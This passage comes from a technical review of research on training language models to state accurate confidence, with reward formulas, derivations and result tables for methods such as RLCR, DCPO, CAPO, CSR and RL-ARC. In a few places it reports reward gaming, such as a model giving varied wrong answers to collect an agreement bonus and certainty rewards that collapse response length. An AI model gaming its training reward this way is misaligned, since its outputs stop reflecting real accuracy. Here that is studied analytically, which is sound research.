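| Mathematics, RLCR | 72.7% | 0.67 | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Mathematics, RLCR after warm-up | 72.2% | 0.78 | 0.08 | 43.8% | 0.66 | 0.18 |

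The correctness-only model stated 90 to 100% confidence for nearly every HotpotQA answer, and its AUROC was at chance level. The RLCR model used the whole confidence range, with many answers between 40 and 80%. In familiar subjects, the second model did about as well as RLCR, and it was better at ranking answers in mathematics. RLCR's advantage was larger on unfamiliar questions, especially after training on HotpotQA.

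An out-of-domain ECE of 0.21 is still a large error. Damani and colleagues also sampled several answers to the same question and added up the average confidence for each distinct answer. Since only one answer can be right, the total should not exceed 100%. On HotpotQA it was close to 100%, but on unfamiliar questions it was often higher, so the model gave too much confidence to contradictory answers.

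The model rewarded only for correctness looked well calibrated on one unfamiliar test, a set of common-sense questions, only because its usual confidence of 85 to 100% happened to match its accuracy of about 90%.

To measure how much the written analysis of uncertainty contributed, the researchers removed it from the RLCR model and prompted the correctness-only model to produce it. On HotpotQA, removing the analysis raised RLCR's ECE from 0.03 to 0.09, while adding it lowered the correctness-only model's ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. Most of the improvement therefore came from the reward, and prompting alone was a poor substitute.

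The warm-up in the last row of the table was a round of fine-tuning on 500 analyses of uncertainty written by another model, DeepSeek-R1. It gave the best calibration, but out-of-domain accuracy fell to 43.8%. Most of the loss came from a formatting habit left over from mathematics training. The model often reached the right answer and then put an unrelated number in the answer field. The researchers discovered this when they read its outputs, having first suspected that fine-tuning had made it forget what it knew. Adding a line to the prompt that warned against numbers in answers to non-mathematical questions brought accuracy back up to 49.8%.

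### Penalties tied to a threshold

A different approach is to make the penalty for an error depend on how cautious the user wants the model to be. Kalai and colleagues, who criticised right-or-wrong scoring, propose a rule with a confidence threshold *t*. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and an error costs t/(1 − t). Answering then earns on average

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

which is positive only when *p* is above *t*. An error costs 1 point at a threshold of 50%, 3 points at 75% and 9 points at 90%.

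Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, used a reward with a similar effect to teach a model to write a marker whenever its reasoning seemed unreliable. A right answer earned 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it, while a wrong answer lost 2 points without the marker and none with it. If p is the chance of being right, the expected score is 5p − 2(1 − p) without the marker and 3.5p with it, so using the marker gives a higher expected score when p is below about 57%. Across six sets of factual questions, the share of wrong answers that carried the marker rose from 38.0% to 58.7%. Such a reward teaches the model to show whether its chance of being right is above or below a single threshold, but not how far it is from that threshold.

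Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), from ByteDance, Carnegie Mellon and Fudan University, tried to cover every threshold at once in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*. They first drew a random *t* for each training question, stated it in the prompt and applied the penalty above, but the model, Qwen3-4B, abstained about equally often whatever the threshold. It declined too many questions even at *t* = 0, where a wrong guess carries no penalty, and still gave wrong answers at *t* = 1.

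The researchers then took the threshold out of the prompt. The model states a confidence *q*, and a program abstains on its behalf whenever *q* is below *t*. The reward is the average score over all thresholds from 0 to 1. To keep the penalties finite, they rescale the scores at each threshold to 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 2t − 1 for abstaining, which doesn't change when answering pays. A right answer counts at thresholds below *q* and becomes an abstention above it, so it earns

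∫₀^q 1 dt + ∫_q^1 (2t − 1) dt = q + (q − q²) = 2q − q²

For a wrong answer the first term is −q, so the reward is −q². These are exactly the rewards RLCR uses. One can therefore read RLCR as training a model for users with every degree of caution, all equally common. Giving some thresholds more weight produces other sound rewards. Tan and colleagues prove that, apart from added constants, every reward under which a model never gains from deliberate errors is a weighted average of this kind.

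Wu and colleagues trained a model only on mathematics, then tested it on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard mathematics problems, and on the factual questions of SimpleQA. They used a smoothed version of ECE.

| Model | BeyondAIME accuracy | BeyondAIME AUROC | BeyondAIME ECE | SimpleQA accuracy | SimpleQA AUROC | SimpleQA ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 29.1% | 0.72 | 0.63 | 6.2% | 0.56 | 0.82 |
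| Qwen3-4B after training | 39.5% | 0.90 | 0.18 | 5.8% | 0.70 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5 | 68.0% | 0.71 | 0.16 | 43.8% | 0.84 | 0.10 |

The small trained model was much better than GPT-5, a far more capable model, at telling which of its own answers to hard math problems were right. GPT-5 was only prompted to state its confidence, so the comparison mainly shows how much targeted training can help.

Wu and colleagues describe the improvement on SimpleQA as a transferable skill, independent of factual knowledge. The result supports this for ranking answers by confidence, but much less for the level of confidence stated. An ECE of 0.46 at 5.8% accuracy implies that the model still stated around 50% confidence on average, even though it got almost every question wrong. Its ECE would have been much lower if it had stated 0% every time.

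The researchers also had the model state its confidence in each step of a solution, although the reward depended only on whether the final answer was right. The results varied with how they combined the step scores into one number. Multiplying ten step scores of 80% gives a suitably low 11% for the whole solution, even though every step looks fairly safe. When the lowest score is used instead, the model has to give at least one step a low score to express doubt about the solution. On BeyondAIME, the AUROC for individual steps was 0.62 before training, 0.74 with multiplication and 0.79 with the lowest score. GPT-5 judged which steps were right, so these figures depend on how well it judged them.

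### Confidence before and after reasoning

A confidence score can describe a model's chance of solving a problem or the chance that one particular solution is right. *CALIBER*, from the AI company Cohere, trains a model to state the first before reasoning and the second after. Before reasoning, the model has seen only the question, so the target is the share of its sampled attempts that succeed. After reasoning, the target is 100% if the answer it just gave is right and 0% if it is wrong. If a model solves a problem in six of ten attempts, the first target is 60% in all ten, while the second is 100% in six and 0% in four.

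The two rewards were hard to train together. All attempts at a question have the same target for the first number, so if the model gives nearly the same number each time, the rewards are nearly identical and provide little training signal for GRPO. The first number then collapsed to a few values. The researchers solved this by training the first number alone for the initial 400 of 500 steps in a 7-billion-parameter model, and for 100 steps in a 30-billion-parameter one.

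The table compares the expected calibration error (ECE) of the second number with that of RLCR. All models trained on the same mathematics problems. In the "swapped" versions, the researchers exchanged the two targets.

| Test questions | RLCR, 7B | Matched, 7B | Swapped, 7B | RLCR, 30B | Matched, 30B | Swapped, 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.092 | 0.028 | 0.024 | 0.029 | 0.022 | 0.087 |
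| Difficult science (GPQA) | 0.149 | 0.093 | 0.123 | 0.130 | 0.025 | 0.143 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 0.161 | 0.082 | 0.128 | 0.144 | 0.111 | 0.256 |
| Obscure facts (SimpleQA) | 0.546 | 0.296 | 0.529 | 0.437 | 0.399 | 0.536 |

Matching each number to its own target gave the lowest ECE on every unfamiliar test. The mathematics results are less reliable because the researchers used the same questions to choose which stage of training to report. The benefit for discrimination was small in the 7-billion-parameter model. Its AUROC was 0.81 on trivia, the same as RLCR's, and slightly lower than RLCR's on GPQA. Most of the model's confidence was in place before it began to reason, since on the unfamiliar tests reasoning raised its confidence by about 5 points on average for right answers and lowered it by about 4 for wrong ones.

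The researchers also tested a simplified version of another method, in which they asked the model only for its confidence before reasoning. With this version, the 30-billion-parameter model gave nearly the same confidence across mathematics problems, with an ECE of 0.023 but an AUROC of only 0.51.

### Agreement with the model's own answers

Some researchers train models to state confidence that matches the consistency of their answers instead of their correctness. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) call this faithful calibration in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*. A model that gives the same answer in 90% of its attempts should say it is 90% confident, whether or not the answer is right. Their reward also includes smaller terms for accuracy and ordinary calibration.

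The method's name comes from an additional step. After writing a response with a confidence for each sentence, the model predicts what share of those numbers match its actual consistency. The training compares this prediction, F_pred, with the measured share, F_gold:

Z = 1 − (F_pred − F_gold)²

When a response has above-average faithfulness, training multiplies the faithfulness part of its GRPO advantage by 1 + Z. The multiplier is 2 if the model predicted its own performance perfectly, and 1.51 if it predicted 20% when the true share was 90%. Training therefore reinforces good responses more strongly when the model also predicted their quality accurately.

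The researchers trained on 2,000 trivia questions and tested on ten datasets, measuring faithfulness on a scale from 0 to 1. For Llama 3.1 8B, average faithfulness rose from 0.60 to 0.77 with ordinary reinforcement learning and to 0.84 with the additional step. For Qwen3-8B, ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it from 0.54 to 0.51, but training with the additional step raised it to 0.83. A separate language model could turn the numerical confidence scores into natural hedges with almost no loss of faithfulness.

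Like output consistency, faithful calibration does not reveal errors that a model repeats every time. Liu and colleagues also report the Brier score between output consistency and correctness. For Qwen3-8B, the score improved from 0.26 under ordinary reinforcement learning to 0.19 under the full method, but for Llama it worsened from 0.20 to 0.26.

### The confidence values a model starts with

Reinforcement learning can reward only the confidence values that a model states, and most models start out stating a narrow range. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled three open models on mathematics problems. Fewer than 5% of responses stated a confidence below 50%, and even for wrong answers, the stated confidence clustered at a few high values.

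The mathematics of the update makes such habits hard to break. Let πᵢ be the probability that the model states the value cᵢ, uᵢ the expected reward for stating it, and J the average reward over all values. The update to the score that determines πᵢ is proportional to

πᵢ · (uᵢ − J)

If the model rarely states a particular confidence value, training is slow to make that value more common, even if it would earn a much higher reward. Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right, and the model states 95% in 99 of 100 attempts and 30% in the other. Under the Brier penalty, the expected gradient towards stating 30% is about 0.004. If the model stated the two values equally often, the gradient would be 0.106, about 25 times as large. At the 1-in-100 rate, a model given eight attempts per question would usually not state 30% even once.

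Wang and colleagues found this pattern when they trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR. The model kept using few distinct confidence values, and although its accuracy was 39.1% lower on one mathematics test than on an easier one, its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. They report that AUROC didn't rise during training, but in their final results, average AUROC on eight mathematics tests rose from 0.72 before training to 0.82 afterwards. The starting habits evidently slow learning but don't stop it. Damani and colleagues also found a smaller benefit with Qwen3-8B, whose ECE on HotpotQA was still 0.23 after RLCR, compared with 0.03 for the older Qwen2.5 base model.

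As a remedy, Wang and colleagues propose widening the range by fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. They sample 50 responses to each question and set each response's confidence target halfway between the model's success rate on the question and the response's own score, which is 100% if it is right and 0% if it is wrong. If the model solves a question 40% of the time, the target is 70% for a right response and 20% for a wrong one. They then select equal numbers of responses for each target value, because otherwise 61% of the targets would be exactly 0 or 100%. The model learns to state low confidence after wrong responses, but it learns reasoning and answers only from right ones.

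With this preparation, RLCR's average ECE fell from 0.145 to 0.086 on eight mathematics test sets and from 0.31 to 0.18 on eight others. AUROC rose from 0.82 to 0.86 on mathematics and from 0.69 to 0.71 on the others. Average confidence also matched differences in accuracy between test sets more closely, with the correlation rising from 0.77 to 0.96 across the mathematics sets and from 0.51 to 0.73 across the others. Fine-tuning alone, by contrast, lowered out-of-domain AUROC from 0.66 to 0.61.

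### Sharpening a signal already present

These rewards could give a model new information about its reliability, or teach it to report information it already had. Guo and colleagues examined a model's internals before and after training with a reward identical to RLCR's. On factual questions, ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy rose only slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%. The share of wrong answers stated with more than 70% confidence fell from 88.6% to 3.9%.

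The researchers used the logit lens, which reads off what a network would output if it stopped at a given layer. Before training, the final layers favoured high confidence digits for right and wrong answers alike. After training, they favoured low digits for many wrong answers, and right answers no longer all received the highest digit. A layer-by-layer comparison of the model's activations before and after training showed that their overall structure had barely changed. Training the model to write the uncertainty marker, by contrast, altered the later layers considerably.

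Guo and colleagues conclude that confidence training mainly improves how a model turns an existing internal signal into a stated number. Their mathematical account of the update fits this view. A small step multiplies the probability of each response by a factor proportional to exp(ηR), where η is the step size and R is the reward. A wrong answer stated with 90% confidence gets a reward of −0.81, while the same answer at 20% gets −0.04, so the update shifts probability from the first response to the second, both of which the model could already produce.

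Similar activations before and after training don't prove that the original signal contained everything the trained model reports. But that conclusion agrees with Kapoor and colleagues' finding that about a thousand graded examples achieve most of what 20,000 do. It would also explain why confidence training only partly carries over to new subjects. When a false association leaves the model in nearly the same internal state as a known fact, a better reward does little to help the model tell them apart.

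## Whether training for accurate confidence lowers accuracy

In eight of nine comparisons, newer methods of training for accurate confidence came within two percentage points of the accuracy of correctness-only training or slightly exceeded it. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 contradict the argument that accuracy would fall much because good reasoning requires a model to put nearly all its probability on one answer to every question. They also show that moving towards calibration lowers accuracy only with particular ways of training.

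### Rewarding certainty alone

The best evidence that certainty itself helps comes from Prabhudesai and colleagues, who raised reasoning scores without using any answer keys. Their reward for a response was

R = −(1/T) · Σₜ H(pₜ)

where T is the number of tokens, pₜ is the model's distribution over the next token at position t, and H is its entropy. A response earns more if the model was nearly certain of each token as it wrote. The researchers sampled five responses per question and used GRPO to reinforce those with lower entropy than the rest.

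They trained six instruction-tuned models from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. For comparison, they also trained each model with a reward for nothing but the right answer format, because a model can gain points on these tests just by learning where to put its answer. These are the scores of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

| Test | Before training | Format reward | Low-entropy reward |
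|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 90.6% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Competition mathematics (MATH-500) | 76.2% | 77.4% | 82.3% |
| AMC competition | 42.3% | 45.8% | 51.8% |
| AIME 2024 competition | 11.0% | 15.6% | 27.0% |
| Difficult science (GPQA) | 31.1% | 33.8% | 36.5% |

Across six models and five tests, the low-entropy reward beat the starting model in all 30 comparisons and beat the format reward in 25. But rewarding certainty doesn't explain the whole gain, because random rewards also raised the Qwen model's average score, from 50.2% to 52.8%. The low-entropy reward raised it to 57.7%.

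There is less evidence about new questions. On every dataset except GSM8K, the models were tested on the same questions they had trained on, though they had trained without the answers. On GSM8K, Mistral gained 11 points and the other five models gained about one point or less.

The method also needs confidence to vary between responses, because GRPO gets no training signal from a group of responses with equal rewards. Low entropy is a useful reward only because a model's more certain responses tend to be correct. Training on this reward removes the differences in confidence that it depends on.

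### When certainty helps and when it hurts

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, analysed rewards that a model computes from its own outputs, including low entropy and agreement with the majority answer. They conclude that all these rewards sharpen the model's initial distribution, so training amplifies the answers the model already prefers and adds no new knowledge.

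Suppose every question has two plausible answers, one of them right, and a model gives its preferred answer 60% of the time. The preferred answer is right on 90% of mathematics questions and 30% of law questions, so the model's sampled answers are right 58% of the time in mathematics and 46% in law. If training raises the probability of the preferred answer to 100%, the model becomes certain of every answer, and its accuracy rises to 90% in mathematics but falls to 30% in law. Raising that probability only in mathematics would keep the gain and avoid the loss, so the gain is not a reason to make the model certain everywhere.

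This also explains the two conditions for success that the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* credits to Agarwal and colleagues (2025): the model's initial answers must be useful, and its confidence must track correctness. A study by He and colleagues found that training on such rewards fails badly when confidence and correctness don't match. Even when the training worked at first, scores later fell, and the timing depended on the starting model rather than on engineering choices. Small training sets prevented the fall, which may be why Prabhudesai and colleagues saw steady gains, since four of their five training sets had 500 questions or fewer.

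Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, trained models on a larger set of 7,500 mathematics problems, using three different certainty rewards. For most models, scores rose for about 20 updates, roughly a third of one pass through the problems, and then declined, sometimes to below the starting level. Most of the early gain came from following instructions better, and reasoning improved little. As training continued, words such as "but" and "wait", which often mark a change of mind, became rarer. Instruction-tuned models benefited little, although every model in the earlier experiment was instruction-tuned.

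*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) reports that rewarding certainty in programming tasks shortened responses from about 7,300 tokens at step 10 to between 731 and 1,049 at step 100, because shorter responses had higher certainty scores regardless of the problem's difficulty. Entropy fell from 1.05 to between 0.10 and 0.21, but problem-solving did not improve. GRPO with an ordinary correctness reward kept responses at about 5,300 tokens and entropy at 0.92, so training for right answers doesn't have to make a model nearly certain.

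*Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) reports the most extreme case, in which two small models grew steadily more certain while their accuracy on a set of math problems fell to zero.

### The gradient conflict

Certainty may be unnecessary in subjects where a model is weak, but removing it could still lower accuracy. Ma and colleagues offer a proof that lowering an overconfident model's confidence conflicts with raising its accuracy.

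For a single question, let R(y) be 1 if response *y* is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let φ(y) be a confidence between 0 and 1 in that response, such as its probability. The model's accuracy A = E[R] and confidence C = E[φ] are the averages of R and φ over its responses. The proof assumes that the model is overconfident, so C is greater than A, and that right responses have higher confidence on average than wrong ones, so Cov(R, φ) is positive.

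In this setting, training can change A and C only by changing how often the model gives each response. The key step compares the direction that raises accuracy with the direction that raises confidence. Measured by the Fisher metric, which judges a step by how much it changes the output distribution, the inner product of the two is simply their covariance:

⟨∇A, ∇C⟩ = Cov(R, φ)

Because this is positive, a step that raises accuracy also raises confidence. A calibration loss ℓ(C, A) has to push C down when the model is overconfident, so the inner product of the accuracy and calibration gradients is

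−(∂ℓ/∂C) · Cov(R, φ)

which is negative. For example, suppose a model solves a problem in 60% of attempts, with 95% confidence in its right responses and 85% in its wrong ones. Its average confidence is 91%. If those two numbers are fixed, the only way to lower the average is to produce more of the 85% responses, and those are wrong.

However, the derivation leaves out part of the calibration loss. The loss depends on the gap between C and A, and training can also close that gap by raising A, which the proof holds fixed. If A can vary and the loss is (C − A)², the inner product becomes

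2(C − A) · [Var(R) − Cov(R, φ)]

This effect on accuracy is never negative for an overconfident model, because when confidence lies between 0 and 1, its covariance with correctness can't exceed the variance of correctness. In the example, the variance is 0.24 and the covariance is only 0.024. If the model improves from solving the problem in 60% of attempts to 70%, its average confidence rises only from 91% to 92%, so the gap between confidence and accuracy shrinks from 31 points to 22. The conflict between accurate confidence and accuracy therefore applies to methods that treat current accuracy as a fixed target and push confidence down towards it.

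The assumption about covariance can also fail. *Momentum for Reasoning* (2026) tracked entropy during correctness-only training at critical tokens, where the choice of token matters most to the reasoning. Entropy started at about 1.6 and fell in both right and wrong responses, but it fell faster and ended lower in the wrong ones. If confidence in whole responses were likewise higher for wrong answers, the covariance would be negative, and lowering confidence would favour right answers.

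### Why opposing steps can lead to the same place

The gradient conflict is compatible with the theorem of Damani and colleagues that a single model can earn the best possible reward for both accuracy and calibration. The theorem concerns the best final model, and two goals that such a model fully meets can still require conflicting updates at a given step of training.

The proof also attaches a fixed confidence to each response, but a model that states its confidence as a separate number can change that number without changing its answer. In the example above, it could state 60% after every attempt without losing any right answers. Any accuracy it lost while learning to do this would be due to the training method.

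One likely cause of lost accuracy is that RLCR, Damani and colleagues' reward, gives each response a single score for both its answer and its confidence, and GRPO applies that score to every token. For example, nearly all attempts at an easy question may be right and state 90% confidence. A right answer stated with 20% confidence then scores below the group average, so training makes its reasoning less likely even though that reasoning led to the right answer.

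### Separate rewards for answers and confidence

Ma and colleagues' remedy is DCPO, short for "decoupled calibration policy optimization". The model writes its reasoning and answer, then a marker, then its confidence. The reasoning tokens get the usual reward for a right answer. The confidence tokens get their own reward,

R_c = −|q − target|, where target = ½ · (group accuracy) + ½ · a

Here *q* is the stated confidence, *a* is 1 if this response is right and 0 if it is wrong, and group accuracy is the share of right answers among the eight attempts at the question. If six of the eight are right, the target is 87.5% for a right attempt and 37.5% for a wrong one. GRPO calculates a separate advantage from each reward and applies it only to that reward's tokens.

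Using the group's accuracy reduces noise, since a single attempt can succeed or fail by luck. Using the absolute difference in the reward is a weaker choice because it isn't a proper scoring rule. Suppose a model solves a question 75% of the time but can't tell its right attempts from its wrong ones. Its average error is smallest if it states 87.5% every time, whereas a squared penalty would be smallest at 75%.

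The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems and compared DCPO with ordinary GRPO, RLCR and CCGSPG, an earlier method that builds the model's token probabilities into GRPO's objective. They averaged the results over five mathematics tests.

| Training | Confidence reading | AIME 2024 accuracy | AIME 2024 AUROC | Average accuracy | Average ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Answer probability | 42.5% | 0.74 | 60.4% | 0.248 |
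| GRPO | Stated confidence | 40.0% | 0.56 | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| CCGSPG | Answer probability | 38.3% | 0.83 | 57.6% | 0.230 |
| RLCR | Stated confidence | 32.8% | 0.82 | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO | Stated confidence | 41.6% | 0.91 | 60.8% | 0.128 |

The two GRPO rows come from the same trained model. Asking it to also state its confidence, which it was not trained to do, lowered its accuracy by three points. RLCR's accuracy is therefore only 0.9 points below GRPO's when both models have to state their confidence, but 3.9 points below when each model does what it was trained to do. The second comparison is the fairer test of the training, and in it DCPO matched GRPO's accuracy.

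RLCR's deficit of 7 to 10 points on AIME 2024 amounts to only two or three problems, because the competition has 30 problems worth 3.3 points each. Still, RLCR trailed GRPO by the most on hard tests, as one would expect from a reward that gives little extra for a right answer when confidence is low. The gap was 0.2 points on MATH-500, 1.1 and 3.4 on two AMC competitions, and 5.1 and 9.7 on two AIME competitions. Programming showed the same pattern, with GRPO solving 94.4% and RLCR 93.1% on the easiest of three tests, and 32.0% and 26.7% on a harder one. DCPO was within a point of GRPO on all three.

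Ma and colleagues tested DCPO by removing its parts one at a time. Without the separation of rewards and gradients, average accuracy fell from 60.8% to 57.3% and ECE doubled to 0.258, which supports their diagnosis. But accuracy also fell, to 58.7%, when they kept the separation and used each attempt's own correctness as the only target. The reasoning and confidence tokens come from the same weights, so a noisy confidence reward can disturb the reasoning even when the two have separate gradients. Using group accuracy as the only target kept accuracy at 60.5% but raised ECE to 0.209.

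### Changing the order without lowering the level

A model can also become better at separating right from wrong answers without becoming less confident overall. Wang and colleagues, whose proof about GRPO and discrimination appears above, developed a method called CAPO, for "calibration-aware policy optimization". GRPO in effect increases the average lead of right responses over wrong ones in log-probability. CAPO instead minimises

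log(1 + exp(−t/τ))

where *t* is the lead in one pair of responses and τ is a constant of about 0.5. The loss is steep when the wrong response is ahead and nearly flat once the right one is well ahead, so training concentrates on pairs in the wrong order. In the earlier example, leads of 0.1 and 1 changed to −0.1 and 3. GRPO's objective counts that as progress, but CAPO's average loss rises from 0.36 to 0.40.

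CAPO also drops correct responses that the starting model gave a low probability, because they may be lucky guesses, and wrong responses that it gave a very high probability, because they may contain a single slip in otherwise sound reasoning. Without this filter, accuracy soon stalled or declined.

In tests on two Qwen mathematics models, confidence ranked answers better after training with CAPO than with GRPO. AUROC on the 2025 AIME was 0.78 with CAPO and 0.63 with GRPO for the smaller model, and 0.79 and 0.54 for the larger one. CAPO's accuracy across six tests was about the same as GRPO's or better. When a program used confidence to choose among several attempts at AIME problems, accuracy was five points higher with CAPO than with GRPO for both models.

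CAPO takes confidence from the same probabilities that produce the answers, a setup in which Ma and colleagues expect training for accurate confidence to conflict with training for accuracy. CAPO avoids this conflict because it is not designed to lower average confidence. It makes right responses more probable relative to wrong ones, which helps both accuracy and the use of confidence to tell right answers from wrong ones. However, it doesn't make the confidence values themselves accurate, and its AUROC compares only attempts at the same question, so it doesn't measure whether the model is more confident in its strong subjects than in its weak ones.

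### Letting wrong answers disagree

Training a model to be inconsistent when it is wrong tests more directly whether good answers require certainty everywhere. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called CSR. Each answer earns the usual point if it is right, plus a weighted bonus equal to the share of the model's other attempts that agree with a right answer or disagree with a wrong one. The model never states a confidence. The researchers calculate it after training from semantic entropy over 16 sampled answers.

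They trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on HotpotQA without the supporting passages, then tested them on it and on three other sets of factual questions. The figures are averages over all four sets.

| Model | Accuracy, correctness only | Accuracy, CSR | AUROC, correctness only | AUROC, CSR | ECE, correctness only | ECE, CSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.9% | 43.0% | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
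| Qwen2.5-7B | 33.8% | 32.9% | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Mistral 7B | 44.3% | 44.3% | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.21 | 0.13 |

After training, the models were nearly as accurate as before, and the consistency of their answers across samples predicted correctness much better. Four other ways of calculating confidence from the same samples gave similar improvements in almost every comparison, so the training had changed the answers themselves, not just their semantic entropy scores.

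When Llama was trained with the agreement bonus but no correctness reward, its accuracy on HotpotQA fell to about 3% within 2,000 training examples, because the model could earn the bonus by giving a different wrong answer each time. The full method still has a milder form of this problem. By the end of training, when the bonus has a weight of 1.2, a wrong answer that no other attempt repeats earns 1.20. A right answer earns 1.00 if it is the only one among eight attempts, and 1.17 if there are two. On the hardest questions, the reward therefore slightly favours unrepeated wrong answers over right ones. This may partly explain why Llama reached only 27.0% on HotpotQA with CSR, against 30.8% with correctness-only training.

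### Confidence in the reasoning as well as the answer

*RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) gives a single reward for the whole response but has the model report two numbers, its confidence in its answer, *q*, and its confidence in its reasoning, *r*. The reward is RLCR's minus λ₁(q − r)² if the answer is right or λ₂r² if it is wrong, where λ₁ and λ₂ are weights. The model therefore does best to express high confidence in an answer only when it is also confident in the reasoning behind it.

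The extra terms make the reward favor underconfidence. If both weights were 1, a model with a 50% chance of being right would get the highest expected reward by stating 40%. This bias could explain some of RL-ARC's lower ECE on unfamiliar questions, where models are usually overconfident, but it wouldn't explain a better AUROC.

RL-ARC lost less accuracy than RLCR in every setting that Lee and Lee tested. This table shows their results on six mathematics tests alongside those of Ma and colleagues on five.

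| Model | Study | Correctness only | RLCR | Newer method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Ma and colleagues | 60.4% | 56.5% | 60.8% (DCPO) |
| Qwen3-14B | Ma and colleagues | 64.3% | 59.8% | 64.5% (DCPO) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Ma and colleagues | 14.1% | 10.6% | 14.1% (DCPO) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Lee and Lee | 56.9% | 54.8% | 56.5% (RL-ARC) |
| Qwen3-8B | Lee and Lee | 66.6% | 66.0% | 66.1% (RL-ARC) |
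| Llama 8B, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | Lee and Lee | 59.5% | 52.1% | 56.7% (RL-ARC) |

RLCR lowered accuracy by 0.6 to 7.4 points. For the same model, Qwen3-8B, the loss was 3.9 points in one study and 0.6 in the other, and Damani and colleagues originally found a loss of less than one point with an older Qwen model. If accuracy and accurate confidence inherently conflicted, the loss would be unlikely to vary this much with the training data and settings. The newer methods did better in every row, but these results come from the researchers who designed the methods, and no study here compares DCPO, CAPO, CSR and RL-ARC with one another. All the models have 14 billion parameters or fewer, so the loss could be different for the largest public models.

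A developer who can't accept any loss of accuracy can leave the answering model alone and train a second predictor to estimate its confidence. In Lee and Lee's experiments, such a predictor ranked Qwen3-8B's mathematics answers as well as RL-ARC did, with an AUROC of 0.83. On unfamiliar questions, its AUROC fell to 0.57, compared with 0.69 for RL-ARC.

Correctness-only training also did worst on unfamiliar questions. Lee and Lee tested the mathematics-trained models on six sets of science, reasoning and factual questions. Qwen3-8B got 51.4% right before training, 47.2% after correctness-only training, 51.0% after RLCR and 51.6% after RL-ARC. The distilled Llama model lost 5.5 points with correctness-only training but only 2.7 with RL-ARC. When the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA instead of mathematics, correctness-only training lowered its accuracy on other kinds of question from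 45.4% to 39.5%, while RL-ARC left it unchanged. Only Qwen2.5-7B trained on mathematics did best with the correctness reward alone, by 0.3 points over RL-ARC.

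## Whether doubt about weak subjects spreads to strong ones

Training a model to express accurate confidence need not reduce its accuracy much, but doubt learned in weak subjects could still spread to strong ones if a single setting controls all of the model's hedging. How far it spreads depends mainly on how well the model can tell questions it will get wrong from ones it will get right.

### A direction for expressed doubt

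Ji and colleagues looked for this setting in three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They asked the models to answer factual questions in one sentence and to hedge when unsure. A larger model then scored how much doubt each answer expressed. For the questions with the most and the least hedged answers, the researchers recorded the activations at the last token of the question, before the model had written anything. The direction is the difference between the two averages:

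r = mean(h, most hedged) − mean(h, least hedged)

Here h is the list of activations in one layer, and the researchers rescaled r to a length of 1. They repeated this for three sets of questions: TriviaQA (written by trivia enthusiasts), Natural Questions (taken from searches), and PopQA (generated from a database of facts about people and things). From the middle layers onward, the three directions were very similar. But all three sets contain short factual questions, so the result doesn't show that a model hedges in the same way on a proof or a legal argument.

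Expressed doubt was only loosely related to how much the models' answers varied. For Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation between expressed doubt and semantic entropy, a measure of this variation, averaged 0.34 but was 0.59 on TriviaQA and 0.05 on PopQA. The mismatch comes partly from the measure. If a model replies "I don't know" every time it is asked a question, it expresses a lot of doubt, but its semantic entropy is zero because all its replies mean the same thing. Llama did this on 31% of the PopQA questions.

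Models also hedge too little when nobody asks them to. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, and hedging only weakly separated wrong answers from right ones (AUROC 0.56).

### Adjusting doubt question by question

Ji and colleagues then used the direction to make expressed doubt follow semantic entropy more closely. When they detected a likely error, they changed the activations as the model wrote its answer:

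h ← h + α · r, where α = max(0, uncertainty − expressed doubt)

Uncertainty here is semantic entropy rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and the researchers also capped α. A question on which the model already expressed enough doubt received no push at all. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Questions | Right answers, before → after | Confident errors, before → after | Declined, before → after |
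|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 71.3% → 70.6% | 23.3% → 19.0% | 5.4% → 8.2% |
| Natural Questions | 50.7% → 47.7% | 40.2% → 26.2% | 9.1% → 19.6% |
| PopQA | 23.5% → 21.0% | 33.7% → 21.6% | 42.8% → 55.8% |
| Average | 48.5% → 46.4% | 32.4% → 22.3% | 19.1% → 27.9% |

Doubt increased most where the model was weak. Llama lost about 11% of its right answers on PopQA and 1% on TriviaQA, where the average doubt in its right answers stayed at 0.16. A single direction therefore doesn't force a model to be equally doubtful about everything.

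Some of the improvement came from disturbing the activations, whatever the direction. On TriviaQA, pushing them in a random direction lowered confident errors to 20.1%, which was most of the reduction achieved by the real direction (19.0%). On Natural Questions, the random direction lowered confident errors only to 35.2%, compared with 26.2% for the real direction.

The selectivity also came from outside the model, because the researchers measured semantic entropy by sampling ten answers to each question. That measurement was noisy because sampled answers sometimes agreed on the main point but added different details, which raised the entropy and led the model to withhold a right answer. A model trained to express doubt would have to work out for itself how much doubt each question warrants.

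### Pushing on every question equally

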